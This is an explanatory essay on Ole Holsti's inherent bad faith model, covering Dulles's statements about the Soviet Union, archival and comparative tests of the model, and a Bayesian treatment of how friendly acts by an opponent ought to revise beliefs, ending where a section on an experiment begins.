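# The inherent bad faith model: Ole Holsti's study of John Foster Dulles and images of the enemy

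## What Holsti measured in Dulles's statements, and what he found

In political psychology, the inherent bad faith model describes someone who treats an opponent's hostility as fixed, and so explains friendly acts as weakness, necessity or trickery. The idea comes from a study of John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. Ole Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, found that when Dulles saw the Soviet Union as less hostile, he also saw it as weaker and less successful, but his overall judgement of the country did not improve. Political psychologists have since studied this model of an opponent more than any other, and have applied it to other cases, such as Israel's early view of the Palestine Liberation Organization.

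### Dulles, the Cold War and the idea of an image

Dulles was a lawyer, a Republican and, for a few months in 1949, a senator from New York. His grandfather and uncle had been Secretary of State. American Heritage's *Which Way America?* traces his piety to a childhood in a parsonage and his precision to the law, and suggests that he came up with his rigid division of the world into good and evil himself.

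Dulles took office in January 1953 under President Dwight Eisenhower, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both building nuclear weapons and leading opposing alliances. Joseph Stalin, the Soviet dictator, died that March. Over the next few years his successors accepted an armistice in Korea, pulled their troops out of Austria, met Western leaders at Geneva and announced cuts in their army, but they also crushed an uprising in Hungary. Dulles is a useful case because his six years in office gave him conciliatory Soviet actions to interpret as well as threats.

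Holsti started from a claim that many students of international politics had taken up since the Second World War: decision-makers act on their image of a situation, which may be inaccurate. The economist Kenneth Boulding, one of the claim's main advocates, argued in *National Images and International Systems* (1959) that a state reacts to the hostility it perceives in another state, whatever the "real" hostility may be. He reasoned that to decide is to pick the most preferred option from a set. Both the set and the order of preference are part of the decision-maker's image, so a fact that never enters the image cannot affect the choice.

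Holsti quotes Boulding's line that the national image is "the last great stronghold of unsophistication", where the enemy is all bad and one's own nation is spotless. He also draws on the political scientist Quincy Wright's suggestion that many international conflicts are between distorted images of states more than between the states themselves.

Writers of the time used "belief system", "image" and "frame of reference" more or less interchangeably, and Boulding used "image" for a state's whole view of itself and its universe. Holsti used "belief system" for a person's complete view of the world and "image" for one part of it, here Dulles's picture of the Soviet Union. This distinction let him ask whether that picture changed with events or whether Dulles's wider beliefs kept it the same.

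Psychology offered reasons to expect that an image of an enemy might not change. In *The Open and Closed Mind* (1960), Milton Rokeach looked at how people handle information from a source they distrust. A person with an open belief system can judge the information separately from its source. A person with a closed one doesn't separate the two, and so distrusts whatever comes from an enemy. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, concerns the discomfort people feel when a belief and a piece of evidence clash. They can relieve it by changing the belief, doubting the evidence, or adding a further belief that reconciles the two, such as "They are only cutting their army because they are broke."

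### How a sentence becomes a score

Holsti studied Dulles's public statements as Secretary of State in speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. To quantify them rather than simply report his own impression, he used evaluative assertion analysis, which breaks a text into simple statements about an object and scores each for direction and strength. Later researchers went to the archives to check whether public statements are a good guide to private belief.

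Osgood, Saporta and Nunnally set out the procedure in *Evaluative Assertion Analysis* (1956). The US Information Agency paid for part of the work, and the trial texts came mostly from Voice of America, the BBC and Radio Moscow. Dulles appears in the sample sentences.

A coder begins by sorting the words. Attitude objects are words for things English speakers disagree about, such as socialism, the Kremlin and Senator McCarthy. Other words, such as "unfair", "liar" and "friendship", carry a judgement that all speakers must share in order to communicate. "Communism" is classed as an attitude object because, although it had practically become a plain term of abuse in the United States, plenty of English speakers elsewhere did not hear it that way.

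Next, the coder masks each attitude object by replacing it with a meaningless pair of letters. A second coder then sees only that "AZ" has broken a promise, and cannot draw on common assumptions about AZ. This precaution matters a good deal when Americans around 1960 are reading a text about the Soviet Union.

The coder then rewrites the masked text as short assertions, each with an actor, a verb and a complement. For example, the invented sentence "The ruthless Soviet rulers may have given up aggression because their economy is failing" yields three assertions. The coder rates each verb from +3 to −3 for how firmly it ties the actor to the complement or separates the two, and a hedge such as "may have" moves the rating towards zero. The coder also rates each complement from +3 to −3 for how favourable it is, then multiplies the two ratings and divides by three, which keeps the result between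 +3 and −3.

| Assertion (invented) | Verb | Complement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZ / are / ruthless | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| AZ / may have given up / aggression | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| AZ / have / a failing economy | +3 | −2 | −2 |

The score in the middle row is positive because the sentence weakly separates AZ from something bad. The coder places AZ on a scale by averaging the scores of all the assertions about AZ that belong on that scale.

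The original method has a single scale, from good to bad, and would leave out the row about the economy. Osgood, Saporta and Nunnally test a word by putting a saint and then a sinner in the actor's place and checking whether both sentences sound natural. Either can be poor or unhappy, so such words describe fortune rather than character. The other two rows average −1, a mildly unfavourable score that doesn't show that the speaker both called the Soviet rulers wicked and reported an improvement in their conduct.

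Holsti therefore scored Dulles's assertions on four separate scales:

- Soviet policy, from friendly to hostile
- Soviet capabilities, from strong to weak
- Soviet success, from success to failure
- the general character of the Soviet Union, from good to bad

On these scales the invented sentence scores −3 for character, +1 for policy and −2 for success, and the three scores are not averaged. Another reason to keep the scales separate is that the 1956 manual lists "strong" and "weak" among the word pairs that carry some moral meaning, with "strong" presumably closer to "good". On a single scale, each remark about Soviet weakness would have lowered the Soviet Union's moral score, and the results would have shown a link between weakness and badness simply because of how coders count words.

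Osgood, Saporta and Nunnally tested the reliability of such scores by having seven coders work through the same material. When the coders picked out the attitude objects by a slow, rule-by-rule method, pairs of them agreed between 64 and 80 per cent of the time. With the quicker masking technique, agreement ranged from 77 per cent to the high eighties, though by then the coders had had more practice. All seven also turned one masked Radio Moscow text about prisoners of war into assertions. A single coder then scored all seven versions, so that any differences would come from the rewriting. The seven rankings of ten attitude objects correlated with one another at between .71 and .98, where 1 would mean an identical order.

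Scores were more consistent when there were more assertions to code. One masked country in the broadcast, evidently the United States, had about 62 assertions per coder, and its final score stayed between −1.46 and −2.16 whoever had done the rewriting. A masked official, apparently of the United Nations, had about six, and the scores ranged from +0.12 to −2.40. The same must hold for Dulles, whose scores are solid in months when he said a lot about the Soviet Union but may swing because of noise when he said little.

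The manual's rule for conditional sentences is another concern. Dulles, like any diplomat, had reason to use such sentences, for example to say what would follow if the Soviet leaders meant what they said. Osgood, Saporta and Nunnally tell the coder to write down both possibilities, that the leaders mean it and that they do not, and to choose later whichever fits the rest of the message. For a mostly hostile speaker, that will usually be the hostile one. If Holsti followed this rule strictly, his method would have removed some of the uncertainty Dulles expressed and made his image of the Soviet Union look more consistent than it was in the speeches.

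### The pattern in the scores

Holsti used correlations to examine which of Dulles's scores on the four scales moved together over his years in office, and in which direction. A correlation runs from +1, when two sets of scores rise and fall together, through 0, when they have no steady relation, to −1, when one rises as the other falls.

If Dulles had held an open image of the Soviet Union, his opinion of it would have risen somewhat in periods when he judged its policy less hostile, and fallen again when the hostility returned. There would be no particular reason for friendlier conduct to coincide with Soviet weakness, since a country can become friendlier while it is doing well.

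| When Dulles saw less Soviet hostility, did he also see | With an open image | In Dulles's statements |
|---|---|---|
| a better Soviet character? | Yes | No |
| a weaker Soviet Union? | No particular link | Yes |
| a less successful Soviet Union? | No particular link | Yes |

So Dulles did register changes in Soviet behaviour. If he had denied them, as a cruder sort of closed mind would have, his policy score would have stayed at the hostile end throughout. He revised his view of Soviet strength and fortunes in response, but not his view of Soviet character.

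The correlations show that two sets of scores moved together, but not that Dulles explained one by the other. Soviet leaders may really have been more accommodating when they were in trouble, in which case an accurate observer would have produced the same link between friendliness and weakness. (Whether his suspicion was reasonable is a separate question from whether he had it.) Also, if a speaker's moral verdict on the character scale stays close to −3, the score has almost no room to fall and hardly varies, so its correlation with anything else carries little information. A verdict that stayed at the bottom of the scale through six years of mixed Soviet behavior would still be evidence of a closed image, but because of the level of the score more than the correlation.

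To see whether Dulles made the connection himself, one has to read what he said about particular events.

### The Soviet troop cuts

In 1955 and again in 1956, the Soviet government announced large cuts to its armed forces. These cuts could be read as conciliatory, since fewer Soviet soldiers seemed to mean less danger to Western Europe.

Dulles explained the Soviet troop cuts differently, and Holsti made this explanation one of his main illustrations. Dulles attributed the cuts partly to necessity, because Soviet industry and agriculture were short of labour. He also attributed them to bad faith, since the discharged men could make more dangerous weapons and the cuts would not necessarily reduce the threat.

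On the four scales, the announced troop cut moves the policy score towards friendly. Dulles's talk of a labour shortage lowers the capability and success scores, and his talk of weapons partly reverses the improvement in policy. The character score doesn't change, because neither explanation credits the Soviet leaders with wanting less tension. Here Dulles openly states the kind of added belief Festinger described, which the correlations alone could not show.

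Both explanations were plausible, because the Eisenhower administration was cutting its own army in the same years, partly to save money, and relying more heavily on nuclear weapons. But the example shows how little the Soviet government could have done to improve Dulles's view of it, since he would have seen the troops as a threat if it had kept them.

*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles*, a later analysis of his public statements, calls this kind of argument "self-sealing" because its advocate can reinterpret any apparent challenge as support. Its examples include Soviet efforts at disarmament and the "peace offensive", the series of friendly gestures that followed Stalin's death. The analysis connects the habit to a tendency to credit good outcomes to one's own efforts and blame bad ones on factors beyond one's control. This tendency adds to Holsti's account. If Soviet leaders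 cut their army because Western pressure had strained their economy, the cut is a success for the pressure, and the natural conclusion is to keep pressing rather than reciprocate.

The troop cuts are one episode, though, and Holsti's scores are averages over many statements. The scores show a pattern in Dulles's public words, but they don't show that he reinterpreted every friendly Soviet act, since an average can hold despite a fair number of exceptions. They also don't show that his view never changed. In *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, a study of how Americans saw the upheaval in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death, Ullrich concluded that Eisenhower and Dulles did change their perceptions of the country and its ideology, but took until 1956 to do it. That fits better with an image that changed very slowly than with one that was permanently closed, and a correlation over Dulles's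 whole term could easily miss a single late change.

### Where the phrase comes from

Holsti appears to have taken the phrase "inherent bad faith" from Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, who wrote of the inherent bad faith of the Communists in *The Necessity for Choice* (1961). Kissinger was making a claim about the Communists, whereas Holsti's "inherent bad faith model" describes how someone sees an opponent, and a person can hold it about an opponent who really is acting in bad faith. The name is easy to misread as a charge that Dulles was insincere, which Holsti did not make.

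Holsti's 1962 article, an extract from a larger study, took up nine pages of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. In 1967 he expanded the material into a chapter of about seventy pages, "Cognitive Dynamics and Images of the Enemy: Dulles and Russia", in the book *Enemies in Politics*. An article with the same main title appeared in *Image and Reality in World Politics*, an issue of the *Journal of International Affairs* that also carried essays on perception in the 1914 crisis, on the Vietnam War, and on the misperceptions that had strained relations between China and America.

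## Tests on the archives and on other leaders

### Public words and private beliefs

Politicians make speeches to persuade people, so a speech may be a poor guide to what the speaker believes. Dulles needed Congress to fund defence and West European governments to accept a rearmed West Germany, and he wanted Moscow to think that American policy would not soften. Each audience gave him a reason to sound more suspicious of the Soviet Union, and more consistently so, than he was. If he did, Holsti measured what Dulles wanted his audiences to hear, and Dulles may have been more open-minded in private.

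The political scientist Robert Jervis made the best-known attack on this kind of research. In *The Costs of the Scientific Study of Politics*, Jervis (1967) criticized the Stanford content analysis studies, in which Holsti, Robert North and Richard Brody scored the messages sent within and between European governments in the six weeks before the First World War. In one of these studies, Holsti (1965) tested whether leaders under growing stress became more preoccupied with time and the immediate future. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that the Stanford method of turning documents into numbers did not measure perceptions or intentions accurately, and so could not yield useful evidence about misperception.

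He was therefore criticising the work on 1914, not the study of Dulles. The 1968 article cites Holsti's long chapter on Dulles in a passage proposing that existing beliefs affect how a person interprets evidence more when the evidence is ambiguous. But the same doubt about measurement applies to the Dulles study. In one respect it applies more strongly, because Holsti had only public statements, whereas the Stanford group had papers that governments meant to keep secret.

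Jervis wrote in a footnote that effective leadership may require decision-makers to voice fewer doubts than they have, but he thought this could only partly explain why they seem so attached to their established views.

North answered in an essay called "Research Pluralism and the International Elephant". The title presumably refers to the fable in which blind men touch different parts of an elephant and describe it differently, which suggests a defence of using many methods side by side. Jervis published a "Reply to Professor North" in June 1968. For Dulles, researchers could settle the matter more directly by reading what he said in private.

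### The Austrian treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France occupied Austria in 1945, and their talks on a treaty to end the occupation dragged on for eight years. In April 1953, a few weeks after Stalin's death, Eisenhower gave a speech called "The Chance for Peace". He asked the new Soviet leaders for deeds, and signing an Austrian treaty was one of the few he named. Two years later the Soviet government offered to sign if Austria became neutral. The treaty is an unusually good test of Dulles's image of the Soviet Union because the administration had said in advance which Soviet actions would impress it.

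Larson (1987), in *Crisis Prevention and the Austrian State Treaty*, worked from private sources: the minutes of the National Security Council, notes of Dulles's telephone calls, and the diary of Emmet Hughes, who wrote Eisenhower's 1953 speech. In his memoir, *The Ordeal of Power*, Hughes recalled that Dulles lost enthusiasm for the speech that spring because he thought outside pressure had produced the Soviet overtures and that the best American response was to keep up the pressure. Holsti found the same reasoning in Dulles's public statements, but Dulles had no reason to think the conversation Hughes recalled was meant for the public.

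The National Security Council discussed the Soviet offer on 21 April 1955. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 245th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), the discussion of Austria began with a reading of the crucial paragraph of the existing policy, which was to "Vigorously resist the neutralization of Austria". The policy allowed concessions if the Austrians, British and French pressed for them, so that the United States would not be blamed for blocking a treaty.

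Bischof (1992), in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955*, follows the rest of the discussion in the minutes. One argument was that the offer suggested Soviet weakness. In any event, it was the first substantial Soviet concession to the West in Europe since the war, and it risked weakening Moscow's hold on Eastern Europe. Eisenhower's last thought was that the Soviet leaders' real target was Germany, presumably because a neutral Austria might tempt West Germans to leave the Western alliance in return for reunification. Although events were moving too fast for the Pentagon, Dulles demanded and got authority to negotiate the treaty.

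The foreign ministers signed the Austrian State Treaty in Vienna on 15 May 1955. Four days later Dulles told the National Security Council that Western toughness since Stalin's death had produced the successes in Germany and Austria.

Dulles gave the same explanation in private as in public. He still had a policy to defend before the Council, but no voters or allies to reassure. The minutes make it hard to believe that he invented his account of Soviet motives for his public speeches.

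The same minutes show Dulles pressing for a deal with the government he distrusted. Holsti's model concerns how a person explains an opponent's friendly acts, and it does not imply that he will reject them. Dulles took the concession and credited it to pressure. Bischof thinks the Kremlin had strategic, political and economic reasons to sign and was probably cutting its losses, which is fairly close to what Dulles believed.

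Larson asked more broadly how two hostile powers come to cooperate at all. According to Bischof, her article uses Austria to test two models. In "tit for tat", a player begins by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move each time. In GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), one side announces a series of small concessions and keeps making them for a while even if it gets nothing back. The psychologist Charles Osgood, who proposed GRIT, had also helped devise the scoring method that Holsti used on Dulles.

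The difference between the models matters when the other side assumes bad faith. An observer who explains the first concession as weakness or a trick will not reciprocate, and a player of tit for tat then stops conceding. A player of GRIT keeps conceding, and each further concession makes the suspicious explanation a little harder to sustain. The events of 1955 look more like GRIT, because the Soviet government made concessions on Austria before it got the Geneva summit that July, and in August it announced a unilateral cut in its army.

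Bischof objects that Larson almost leaves out the Austrians, so that a reader might think the great powers would have concluded the treaty without an Austrian government. The chancellor, Julius Raab, and the diplomat Bruno Kreisky had pursued their own talks with Moscow and promoted neutrality as the way to reach a settlement. If the Austrians were responsible for much of the settlement, the treaty is weaker evidence about how Washington and Moscow learned to interpret each other's intentions, though the episode is still good evidence of how Dulles explained the treaty when he had to.

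### Taking the credit

*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* uses only Dulles's public statements, so on its own it is open to the same doubt as Holsti's study. Besides the peace offensive and disarmament, it covers brinkmanship, the practice of going to the edge of war to make an opponent back down.

Brinkmanship concerns American threats. In a January 1956 interview with *Life* magazine, Dulles defended the practice, arguing that a readiness to go to the brink had kept the peace. This argument is hard to disprove. If the opponent backs down, a defender can say the threat worked. If the opponent does not, the defender can say it is more dangerous than anyone thought and the next threat should be firmer. Nobody can rerun the crisis without the threat to see whether the opponent had meant to attack.

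Dulles's report to the Council on 19 May is a private example of the credit-taking that the study finds in all three of its cases. The study concludes that self-sealing arguments hinder self-evaluation and make change very difficult. Dulles did change, so "very difficult" is more accurate than "impossible" would be.

### The change of 1956

In a 2014 doctoral thesis, Ullrich asks why a government so preoccupied with the Soviet threat was so slow to notice what was happening in Moscow. The thesis draws on Dulles's papers, records of his telephone calls and the files of the National Security Council. Domestic politics, relations with allies and public opinion all played a part, but Ullrich gives most weight to an ingrained picture of the Soviet leaders as expansionist, conspiratorial Stalinists bent on destroying the West. Ullrich compares this picture to a dam, behind which signs of change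 piled up for three years without altering Washington's view. Some officials even thought the changes increased the danger.

In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, denounced Stalin in a closed session of the party's 20th Congress, and the text of this "secret speech" reached the West within months. Ullrich finds that by the end of the year neither Eisenhower nor Dulles still regarded the Soviet leaders as Stalinists, and both had come to question whether the rigid view of Soviet Communism was accurate or useful.

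Khrushchev's secret speech to his own party finally moved them, after they had resisted the evidence of the Austrian treaty, the troop cuts and the Geneva summit. Those earlier moves were all aimed at least partly at the West, and a suspicious observer could put any of them down to pressure or trickery. The speech is harder to explain as a show for foreigners, because Khrushchev took a real risk by attacking Stalin, under whom everyone in the hall had made a career. Leaders who resist the first kind of evidence but accept the second are stubborn and slow, but they can still change their minds.

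This doesn't refute Holsti's finding, since someone can stop seeing the Soviet leaders as Stalinists and still think the Soviet system wicked. On Holsti's scales, that change might affect the score for policy but not the score for character. The congress fell almost exactly halfway through Dulles's term, so a simple check would be to compare his judgements of Soviet character before and after it.

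Even that check might miss the change, because Dulles's public statements could have lagged behind his private views. Ullrich's chapter on the first American reactions to the congress is titled "Public Suspicions and Private Doubts". The private record matches the public one in 1955, but the two seem to have differed for a time in 1956. If so, Holsti's scores would be a fair guide to Dulles's beliefs in the first half of his term but would make him look more rigid than he was during part of the second half.

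Ullrich's account also weakens the link between the image and Dulles's personality. Most policymakers in the administration rejected the early signs of change, and most of them, unlike Dulles, had not been raised in a minister's household. If the whole government held this image, Dulles's religion and his habit of dividing the world into good and evil explain less than Holsti's readers have often assumed. They may still explain why he held it with such conviction.

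### Kennedy, Kissinger and two earlier secretaries

Douglas Stuart and Harvey Starr compared Dulles with President John F. Kennedy and Henry Kissinger in *The "Inherent Bad Faith Model" Reconsidered* (1981), which helps show how much of what Holsti found was peculiar to Dulles. Starr then wrote a book about Kissinger, *Henry Kissinger* (1984). He combined psychohistory, which looks for the sources of adult beliefs in a person's life, with content analysis of material from different stages of Kissinger's career, and compared the results with those for Dulles.

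Comparing different career stages helps with the problem of public speech. As a Harvard professor, Kissinger had readers to impress but no alliance to hold together. If his picture of the Soviet Union had stayed the same when he moved into government, the demands of office could hardly have produced it. Starr also studied Kissinger's view of China. A person who thinks all Communists act in bad faith should hold the same unchanging image of both countries.

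The pattern seems to have fitted Dulles better than Kissinger, whose judgement of the Soviet Union responded more to its conduct, although Kissinger had written in 1961 of the inherent bad faith of the Communists. By 1972 he had helped to negotiate limits on nuclear missiles with Moscow and to open relations with Beijing. He may have changed his mind, or he may have decided that good faith was unnecessary so long as each side had an interest in keeping the bargain. We cannot tell which from his policy alone, as we saw with Dulles and the Austrian treaty.

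Kennedy is harder to interpret because he had less than three years in office, and they included both the Cuban missile crisis and a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In June 1963 he publicly asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union, but by then he was dealing with a Soviet leader who had recently backed down over Cuba. Kissinger faced Leonid Brezhnev at a time when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear missiles. Because the Soviet Union was rather different in each man's time, some of the difference in the three men's judgements will come from the country and some from the men themselves, and the scores cannot separate the two.

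Crawford (1985), in *Decision-Making in National Security Affairs*, reduced this problem by comparing Dulles with two other Secretaries of State from the early Cold War, James Byrnes and Dean Acheson. Crawford, a US Army major, profiled each man's central beliefs on 24 dimensions and matched the profiles to three theoretical types of decision-maker. Dulles fitted the "cognitive" type, who defines problems mainly through his existing beliefs, and Acheson fitted the "analytic" type. But Crawford chose the three men partly because he expected each to fit a different type, so the fact that they did is mild support at best. The same worry applies to Dulles himself, who became the standard example because he was so striking.

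### Reagan and Gorbachev

Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. In the Kremlin in May 1988, he said he had been talking about another time, another era. By then he had met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at four summits. Reagan's initial view of the Soviet Union was as hostile as Dulles's, so his change of view is a useful case for studying what can shift such an image.

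Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines three cases: Reagan's second term, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, interviewed former officials, and compared three accounts of how observers work out an adversary's intentions.

| Account | What observers go by | Example from Reagan's second term |
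|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Costly actions, such as ending a foreign intervention | The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan |
| Capabilities | Large changes in armed forces | The troop cut Gorbachev announced in December 1988 |
| Selective attention: leaders | Vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings | The summits |
| Selective attention: intelligence agencies | The military inventories they specialise in tracking | Counts of Soviet weapons |

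The first two accounts assume that observers look for costly signals, acts that a hostile state would find hard to fake. Selective attention is Yarhi-Milo's own account, and it fitted the three cases better than either of the others. On this view, leaders sometimes overlook costly signals and give more weight to information that the adversary could easily fake but that engages their emotions.

Part of her account closely resembles Holsti's, and she cites his 1962 article. In her account, leaders who take office with a more hawkish view of an adversary tend to explain even its costly reassurances as deception or as the product of its economic or domestic interests. Dulles gave both explanations for the Soviet troop cuts, although according to the capabilities account they should have persuaded him.

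By that reasoning, Reagan should have stayed suspicious. Yarhi-Milo's emphasis on vividness can explain why he did not, since hours of talking with Gorbachev gave him a kind of evidence that missile counts could not. Yet Dulles had also met Soviet leaders in person, at Berlin, Vienna and Geneva, and he changed his mind because of a speech he did not hear. Meetings may help only when the other leader is as different from his predecessors as Gorbachev was. Yarhi-Milo notes that her theory cannot predict when observers will change their minds, only who is more likely to, given their initial beliefs. She also does not address whether the observers were right about their adversaries.

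A study of one leader can show that a pattern of interpretation existed, that it lasted for years and, with private papers, that the leader meant it, but not how common the pattern is or whether the leader's character, the office or the opponent's conduct produced it. Comparing people who faced the same opponent at the same time helps answer those questions. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until November 1987, saw most of the same Soviet concessions as the president and remained deeply suspicious of Gorbachev. He had missed the Geneva and Reykjavik summits, which fits the idea that personal impressions matter, but he may also have been harder to convince than Reagan from the start.

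## When dismissing a friendly act is a mistake: the logic and the experiments

Weinberger's suspicion of Gorbachev may have been reasonable given what he knew in 1987, even though it looks wrong in hindsight. The same could be true of Dulles. To call anyone's distrust a mistake, we need a standard that doesn't depend on how events turned out.

### Jervis's defence of suspicion

Some scholars of the early Cold War treated distrust of Soviet offers as almost pathological. Osgood gave the example of people in the West who turn against a man or a proposal because the Soviets have praised it. He attributed this to "psycho-logic", the tendency to assume that good things go with good and bad with bad. In his 1968 article, Jervis replied that the reaction can be perfectly logical. Someone who believes that the Soviet Union is aggressive and that its interests conflict with his own country's has reason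 to examine more carefully whatever the Soviets praise.

Jervis also thought the critics expected too much of the evidence. With one eye shut, a person cannot tell a nearby golf ball from a more distant basketball if both make the same pattern on the retina, and nobody would call a wrong guess a distortion. Such cases are rare in vision but common in international politics, where the signs of a state's intentions are mixed with noise and deception. An observer also cannot rebuild a theory around every stray fact. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, but he crossed out his first reading and missed the chance to discover Neptune. Jervis was reluctant to blame him, because scientists who gave up a good theory at every odd reading would make no progress.

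Jervis's most uncomfortable example is Winston Churchill. In the 1930s Churchill believed that Nazi Germany was bent on conquest, while Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, believed that Britain could satisfy Hitler. Both men interpreted ambiguous facts to fit what they already believed. Churchill did not check whether Chamberlain's view explained each German move better than his own. Jervis concedes in a footnote that, to the extent that fear of war shaped the appeasers' view of Hitler, they had a psychological motive that their opponents lacked.

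This defends suspicion in general but doesn't excuse every instance. Jervis thought that decision-makers more often cling to a view too long than drop it too soon, and more often exaggerate other states' hostility than miss it. His last hypothesis, which comes closest to a test, is that people overlook the fact that evidence for their own theory may fit a rival theory too. As long as Hitler demanded only areas where Germans lived, his demands were consistent with either unlimited ambitions or a wish only to unite the Germans. His takeover of the Czech lands in March 1939 fitted only the first explanation, and it convinced the appeasers that he had to be stopped.

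Most acts are less clear-cut than that one. They fit both explanations, but one better than the other, so an observer needs a way to measure how much better.

### What a friendly act should do to a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

odds of hostility after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

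The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if the opponent is hostile, divided by its probability if the opponent is peaceful. The act lowers the probability that the opponent is hostile if the ratio is below 1, raises it if the ratio is above 1, and doesn't change that probability if the ratio is 1.

Each row of the table starts with an observer who is 90 per cent sure that an opponent is hostile, which is odds of 9 to 1. The figures are invented.

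| Act | Probability if hostile | Probability if peaceful | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Belief in hostility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of talks | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| Costly signal | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |
| Hostile act | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 18 to 1 | 95% |

Offering talks is easy, and a hostile state might do it to buy time, so the observer is right to stay suspicious. A costly signal is much harder to fake. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) give the examples of cutting military investment, passing up an easy chance to expand, and buying mainly defensive weapons. An observer who is still 90 per cent sure that the state is hostile after such an act has made a mistake.

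The mistake is to treat a plausible hostile motive for a friendly act as enough reason to leave belief in hostility unchanged. The starting figure may rest on years of bad experience, and it is reasonable to look for a hostile motive. A hostile state that is short of workers may well cut its army, so a labour shortage makes a troop cut less informative. Suppose the shortage raises the probability that a hostile state would make the cut from 0.05 to 0.4. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and belief in hostility falls from 90 per cent to 82, instead of to 36. To stay at 90, the observer has to think that a hostile state was just as likely as a peaceful one to make the cut, and a plausible motive shows only that a hostile state could have made it.

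It is therefore a mistake to treat every friendly act as uninformative just because a hostile state could have done it, no matter how much the opponent gave up. People often make this mistake by counting their suspicion twice. They reason that the opponent is hostile, so the offer must be a trick, but the odds of 9 to 1 already include everything they knew about the opponent's hostility before the offer arrived.

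The damage from dismissing friendly acts builds up if the observer still counts hostile ones, because the observer can then become more convinced that the opponent is hostile but never less. Suppose the opponent sends the costly signal and later commits the hostile act. An observer who weighs both ends up at 53 per cent, whereas one who starts from the same belief but ignores the signal ends up at 95 per cent.

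A simple check for this fault is to ask what the observer would have concluded if the friendly act had not happened. In the example, a hostile state fails to offer talks 50 per cent of the time and a peaceful one 20 per cent of the time. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raises belief in hostility to 96 per cent. Anyone who accepts that must also lower their belief in hostility when an offer comes. The same question applies to Dulles's reading of the Soviet troop cuts.

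Small friendly acts are especially easy to dismiss. Jervis suggested that people can more easily absorb unwelcome information without changing their minds when it arrives bit by bit, because they can ignore each piece or treat it as an exception. Under Bayes' rule, the effects of independent pieces of evidence on the odds multiply, so four independent offers, each as informative as the offer of talks, would lower the observer's confidence that the other state is hostile from 90 per cent to 58. In practice, repeated offers are seldom independent. A state that offers talks once as a trick will probably do so again, so later offers should count for less. They would still count for something if a hostile state were more likely than a peaceful one to stop making them.

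One safeguard Jervis proposed is to decide before events occur what evidence would count for and against a belief. In the example, the observer writes down the two probabilities before the act and cannot adjust them afterwards to protect the conclusion. Eisenhower had done something like this with the Austrian treaty.

### Why being right is no excuse

If the opponent really is hostile, an observer who ignores friendly acts will be confident and correct, but he would have been just as confident that a peaceful opponent behaving the same way was hostile. Whether he is right depends on which opponent he happens to face, so Churchill's foresight about Hitler is weak evidence that he was good at judging foreign governments in general.

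A careful observer can also trust a hostile state too much, because by the figures in the table, one hostile state in twenty would send the costly signal. Jervis thought scholars had been too unsympathetic to people who turned out to be wrong, since the evidence at the time may have favoured the wrong view.

A belief is also different from a policy, and a 36 per cent chance of hostility is still high enough to justify a strong defence. If trusting a hostile state would do ten times as much harm as rebuffing a peaceful one, caution is the better choice whenever the chance of hostility is above one in eleven. Jervis also argues that leaders who see too much hostility might not serve their own values by correcting for it, if they would much rather risk an unnecessary arms race than be fooled. But they need an honest estimate to make that choice, and leaders who never lower their estimate cannot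 find out when caution is no longer justified.

### The Iran agreement and the trouble with starting beliefs

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The limits would have hindered a government set on building a bomb, so accepting them was a costly signal. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, used the agreement in two survey experiments on the American public to test whether people with different outlooks drew the same lesson from such a signal.

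The people most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to readily accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and find fault with evidence that does not.

Different starting beliefs could sometimes have produced the same pattern without any bias. If one person is 99 per cent sure that Iran is hostile and another is 90 per cent sure, and both give the agreement the likelihood ratio of the costly signal in the table, the first person's confidence falls only to 86 per cent and the second's falls to 36. The gap between them grows from 9 points to 50, although both followed Bayes' rule and read the signal identically.

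That only works if the sceptics begin close to certainty. With starting beliefs of 70 and 30 per cent, the same signal should move the sceptic by 57 points and the more trusting person by 27, because the trusting person's belief has less room to change. In the experiments the sceptics moved less, which suggests that people did read the signal differently. But a sceptic might have had reasons for this, such as thinking that Iran could cheat at undeclared sites, or that sanctions had hurt so much that any Iranian government would have signed. The study is good evidence that observers give the same act different weight, but weaker evidence that the sceptics were unreasonable.

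Leaders seem to vary in a similar way. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) reported a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Costly signals changed the politicians' assessments, as they changed the public's. How credible a politician found the signals depended on his or her general disposition in foreign policy, not on military or political experience. The result supports the Iran study only indirectly, because the signals concerned resolve, or willingness to stand firm in a dispute, and a state can be resolute without being hostile.

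### A game with known odds

Experimenters can remove the problem of starting beliefs by assigning those beliefs to participants. Yoder and Haynes did this to study the security dilemma, in which states with no hostile aims arm for their own safety and frighten each other into arming further. Offensive realists argue that states cannot escape this dilemma because they can never be sure of one another's intentions and must assume the worst.

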